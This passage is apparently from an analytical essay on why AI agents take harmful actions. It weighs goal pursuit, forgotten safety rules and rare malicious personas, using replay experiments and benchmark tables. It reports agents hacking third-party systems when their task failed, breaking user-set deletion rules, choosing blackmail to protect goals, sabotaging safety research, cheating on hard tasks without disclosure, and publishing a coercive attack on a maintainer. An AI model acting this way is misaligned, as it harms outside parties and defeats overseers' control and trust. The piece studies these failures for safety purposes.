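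Anthropic then changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When the run was replayed from the moment the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When the run was replayed from the model's long deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. This is strong evidence for goal pursuit, because someone who broke into computers out of malice would have little reason to accept an offer to stop without penalty. The incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also fits this explanation, since that model attacked third parties after failing to find a way to abort its task.

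The research model eventually stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but in replays from the same point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If instead some runs are inclined to stop and others are not, many might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The same uncertainty applies to the erratic author's bad behaviour.

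The agent's own recent actions also carried it along. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, at various distances before a harmful action:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Under a mixture of authors, the odds of stopping would decline somewhat with each further attack, because each one is evidence that the author ignores reminders. If every attack counted equally, the odds would shrink by the same factor at each turn. Instead, they shrink by a factor of about 7 after one turn, then by 1.5 and 1.2. Most of the drop occurs when the reminder is no longer the last thing in the context, which looks more like a model giving special weight to the latest message than like one steadily inferring who the author is.

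AISI also saw this kind of persistence when it tested whether models would undermine safety research. Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

### Rules the agent no longer applies

The agents in the hacking exercises had hardly any rules to forget. Shen and colleagues, whose theorem about accumulating hazards came up earlier, tested forgetting on its own. In their experiment, a user sets a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, and the agent follows it. After some unrelated and harmless conversation, in which nobody attacks the agent or tries to mislead it, the user asks it to resume the task.

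Each of 103 scenarios had four versions. The history was short or long, and the rule appeared either in the latest request or only in the earlier history. The researchers ran every version five times. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
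|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

For these models, the rate of rule-breaking jumps only when the history is long and nobody repeats the rule, whereas a character who disregards rules should break them at much the same rate in all four versions. In 11.5% of matched pairs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%), GPT-5.5 completed the task safely when the rule was repeated and unsafely when it wasn't. The small Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. With a long history, it broke the rule in 17.5% of runs even when the request repeated it.

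The risk of this kind of harm adds up quickly across tasks. If an agent resumed 20 such tasks and the risks were independent, a 12.4% rate would give it a 93% chance of breaking at least one rule. The experiment doesn't show how the rate grows between a short history and a long one, so we can't tell from it whether a run ten times as long would be much worse.

Shen and colleagues reduced the rate for GPT-5.5 to zero with a program that stores each rule, copies the relevant ones into new requests, and checks every proposed action before carrying it out. The comparison between the four versions identifies the cause, but this result doesn't, because the check would also stop a malicious character from breaking those rules.

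### Why a low rate needn't mean a rare character

Agents sometimes do harm in only a few percent of runs, and it is tempting to conclude that a few percent of runs draw a bad character. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, show another way to get a low rate. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing someone. They split the harm rate into two factors:

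P(harm) = P(the agent decides either way) × P(it chooses harm, given that it decides)

An agent that does harm in 2% of runs might decide whether to do harm in every run and rarely choose it, which would fit a rare character. Or it might reach that decision in only 4% of runs and choose harm in half of them. In the simulated mailboxes that Jaipersaud and Creager built, where the agent had to discover the conflict by reading emails, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the agent never reached a decision, not from refusals. A more capable agent that found the relevant emails more often could therefore do more harm without any change in character.

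The model was also more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe. The researchers had it compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harms by severity, then used its answers to score each goal and each harm. The sum of the two scores predicted more than half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts that weren't used in the fitting. The chance appearance of a spiteful author wouldn't depend on the importance of the goal. But the study tested one older and fairly small model, and its clearest results come from questions the model answered with a single token.

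*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of reasoning models into bias, the systematic part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the random part that differs between them. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned and acted for longer. If the same holds for harmful acts, long runs should have more scattered accidents, and consistent pursuit of a wrong goal should account for a smaller share of the harmful acts.

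Splitting error into bias and variance is less informative for rare harm than it sounds. If a harmful run counts as 1, a harmless run counts as 0, and the chance of harm is p, the average squared error is p. Bias contributes p² and variance contributes p(1 − p), so variance's share of the error is 1 − p. That share is 17% for an attack that recurs in 83% of replays, and 99.9% for a saboteur who appears in one run out of 1,000, however carefully that saboteur plans. Plain mistakes and rare characters would both produce high variance, and only reading the runs can tell them apart.

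### Cases that do look like a character

The best example of an erratic persona is still the Claude that ran a vending machine and promised to deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The promise didn't help the business, and no obstacle prompted it. A human shopkeeper might write the same thing, so sampling from a mixture of human authors explains it better than goal pursuit or forgetting does. But the promise was harmless, and one episode is very little evidence of how often such lapses would be dangerous.

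Spite is harder to find, but one incident comes close. An autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after the maintainer rejected its code. Offended contributors to open-source projects have long written such posts, so a predictor of human text could easily continue a rejection with one. In a report on agent failures in simulations, Anthropic (2026) instead describes the post as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision, which would make it a means to the agent's goal. Without replays of the moment after the rejection, we can't tell whether the agent acted out of spite or to get its code accepted. Both could be true, since an angry character might well want the decision reversed.

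*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects cases in which a closer look changed the first explanation of a model's motives. For example, some Claude models refused to help with research on reducing self-preservation in AI, which looked like a sign of self-interest. Anthropic later investigated similar refusals and found that the model may have mistaken the request for a jailbreak attempt.

Everyday failures tend to be more common on harder tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that agents cheat quite commonly on very difficult tasks in long runs, usually without saying so, and that such problems mostly occur on larger tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. This is one researcher's experience and not a measurement, but a rare character wouldn't explain why the failures are more common on hard tasks.

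### When the character has the goal

The mixture could still explain where the behaviour comes from. A model could attack a stranger's project because it is playing a character who will do anything to win a hacking contest. Both accounts would then be true, since the persona would explain why the model has that goal and the goal would explain what it does next.

The biased reasoning of Mythos 5 fits a human character fairly well. People who have put hours into a plan are also good at explaining away reasons to drop it, and the training text includes many such people. Anthropic looked for the source of the bias in the model's training and found no single cause. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the model didn't learn it that way. However, reward-seeking increased during the training of o3, which shows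 that reinforcement learning can make a model more focused on satisfying its grader, perhaps more single-minded than any author in the corpus.

A more direct test would be to examine the network's internal activity when an agent commits to an attack. If features like the toxic persona became active then, a malicious character would be a better explanation than a diligent one with poor judgement. Anthropic's interpretability tests on Mythos 5 instead looked for unstated doubts about whether the model's surroundings were simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the tests found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tool that reads the signals can report ones that aren't there.

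Even if a character is responsible, the calculations for the erratic author don't apply, because a character with a weight of 80% in some situation isn't rare in that situation. The overall risk then depends on how often the situation comes up, as with the requests for prison survival tools.

Suppose one run in 10,000 gives an agent an impossible task and an open internet connection, and the agent does harm in 80% of such runs. The overall rate of harm is then 8 in 100,000 runs. A saboteur character with a weight of 0.008% who always does harm would produce the same rate. But if a company starts 1,000 copies of the agent under those conditions, goal pursuit would lead to about 800 harmful runs, while the saboteur would most likely not appear in any of them.

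The two causes also call for different tests. With either one, there is a 79% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen runs would include no harm. A tester who built the impossible task would probably see the goal-driven harm on the first attempt, but no particular task would bring out the saboteur. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.
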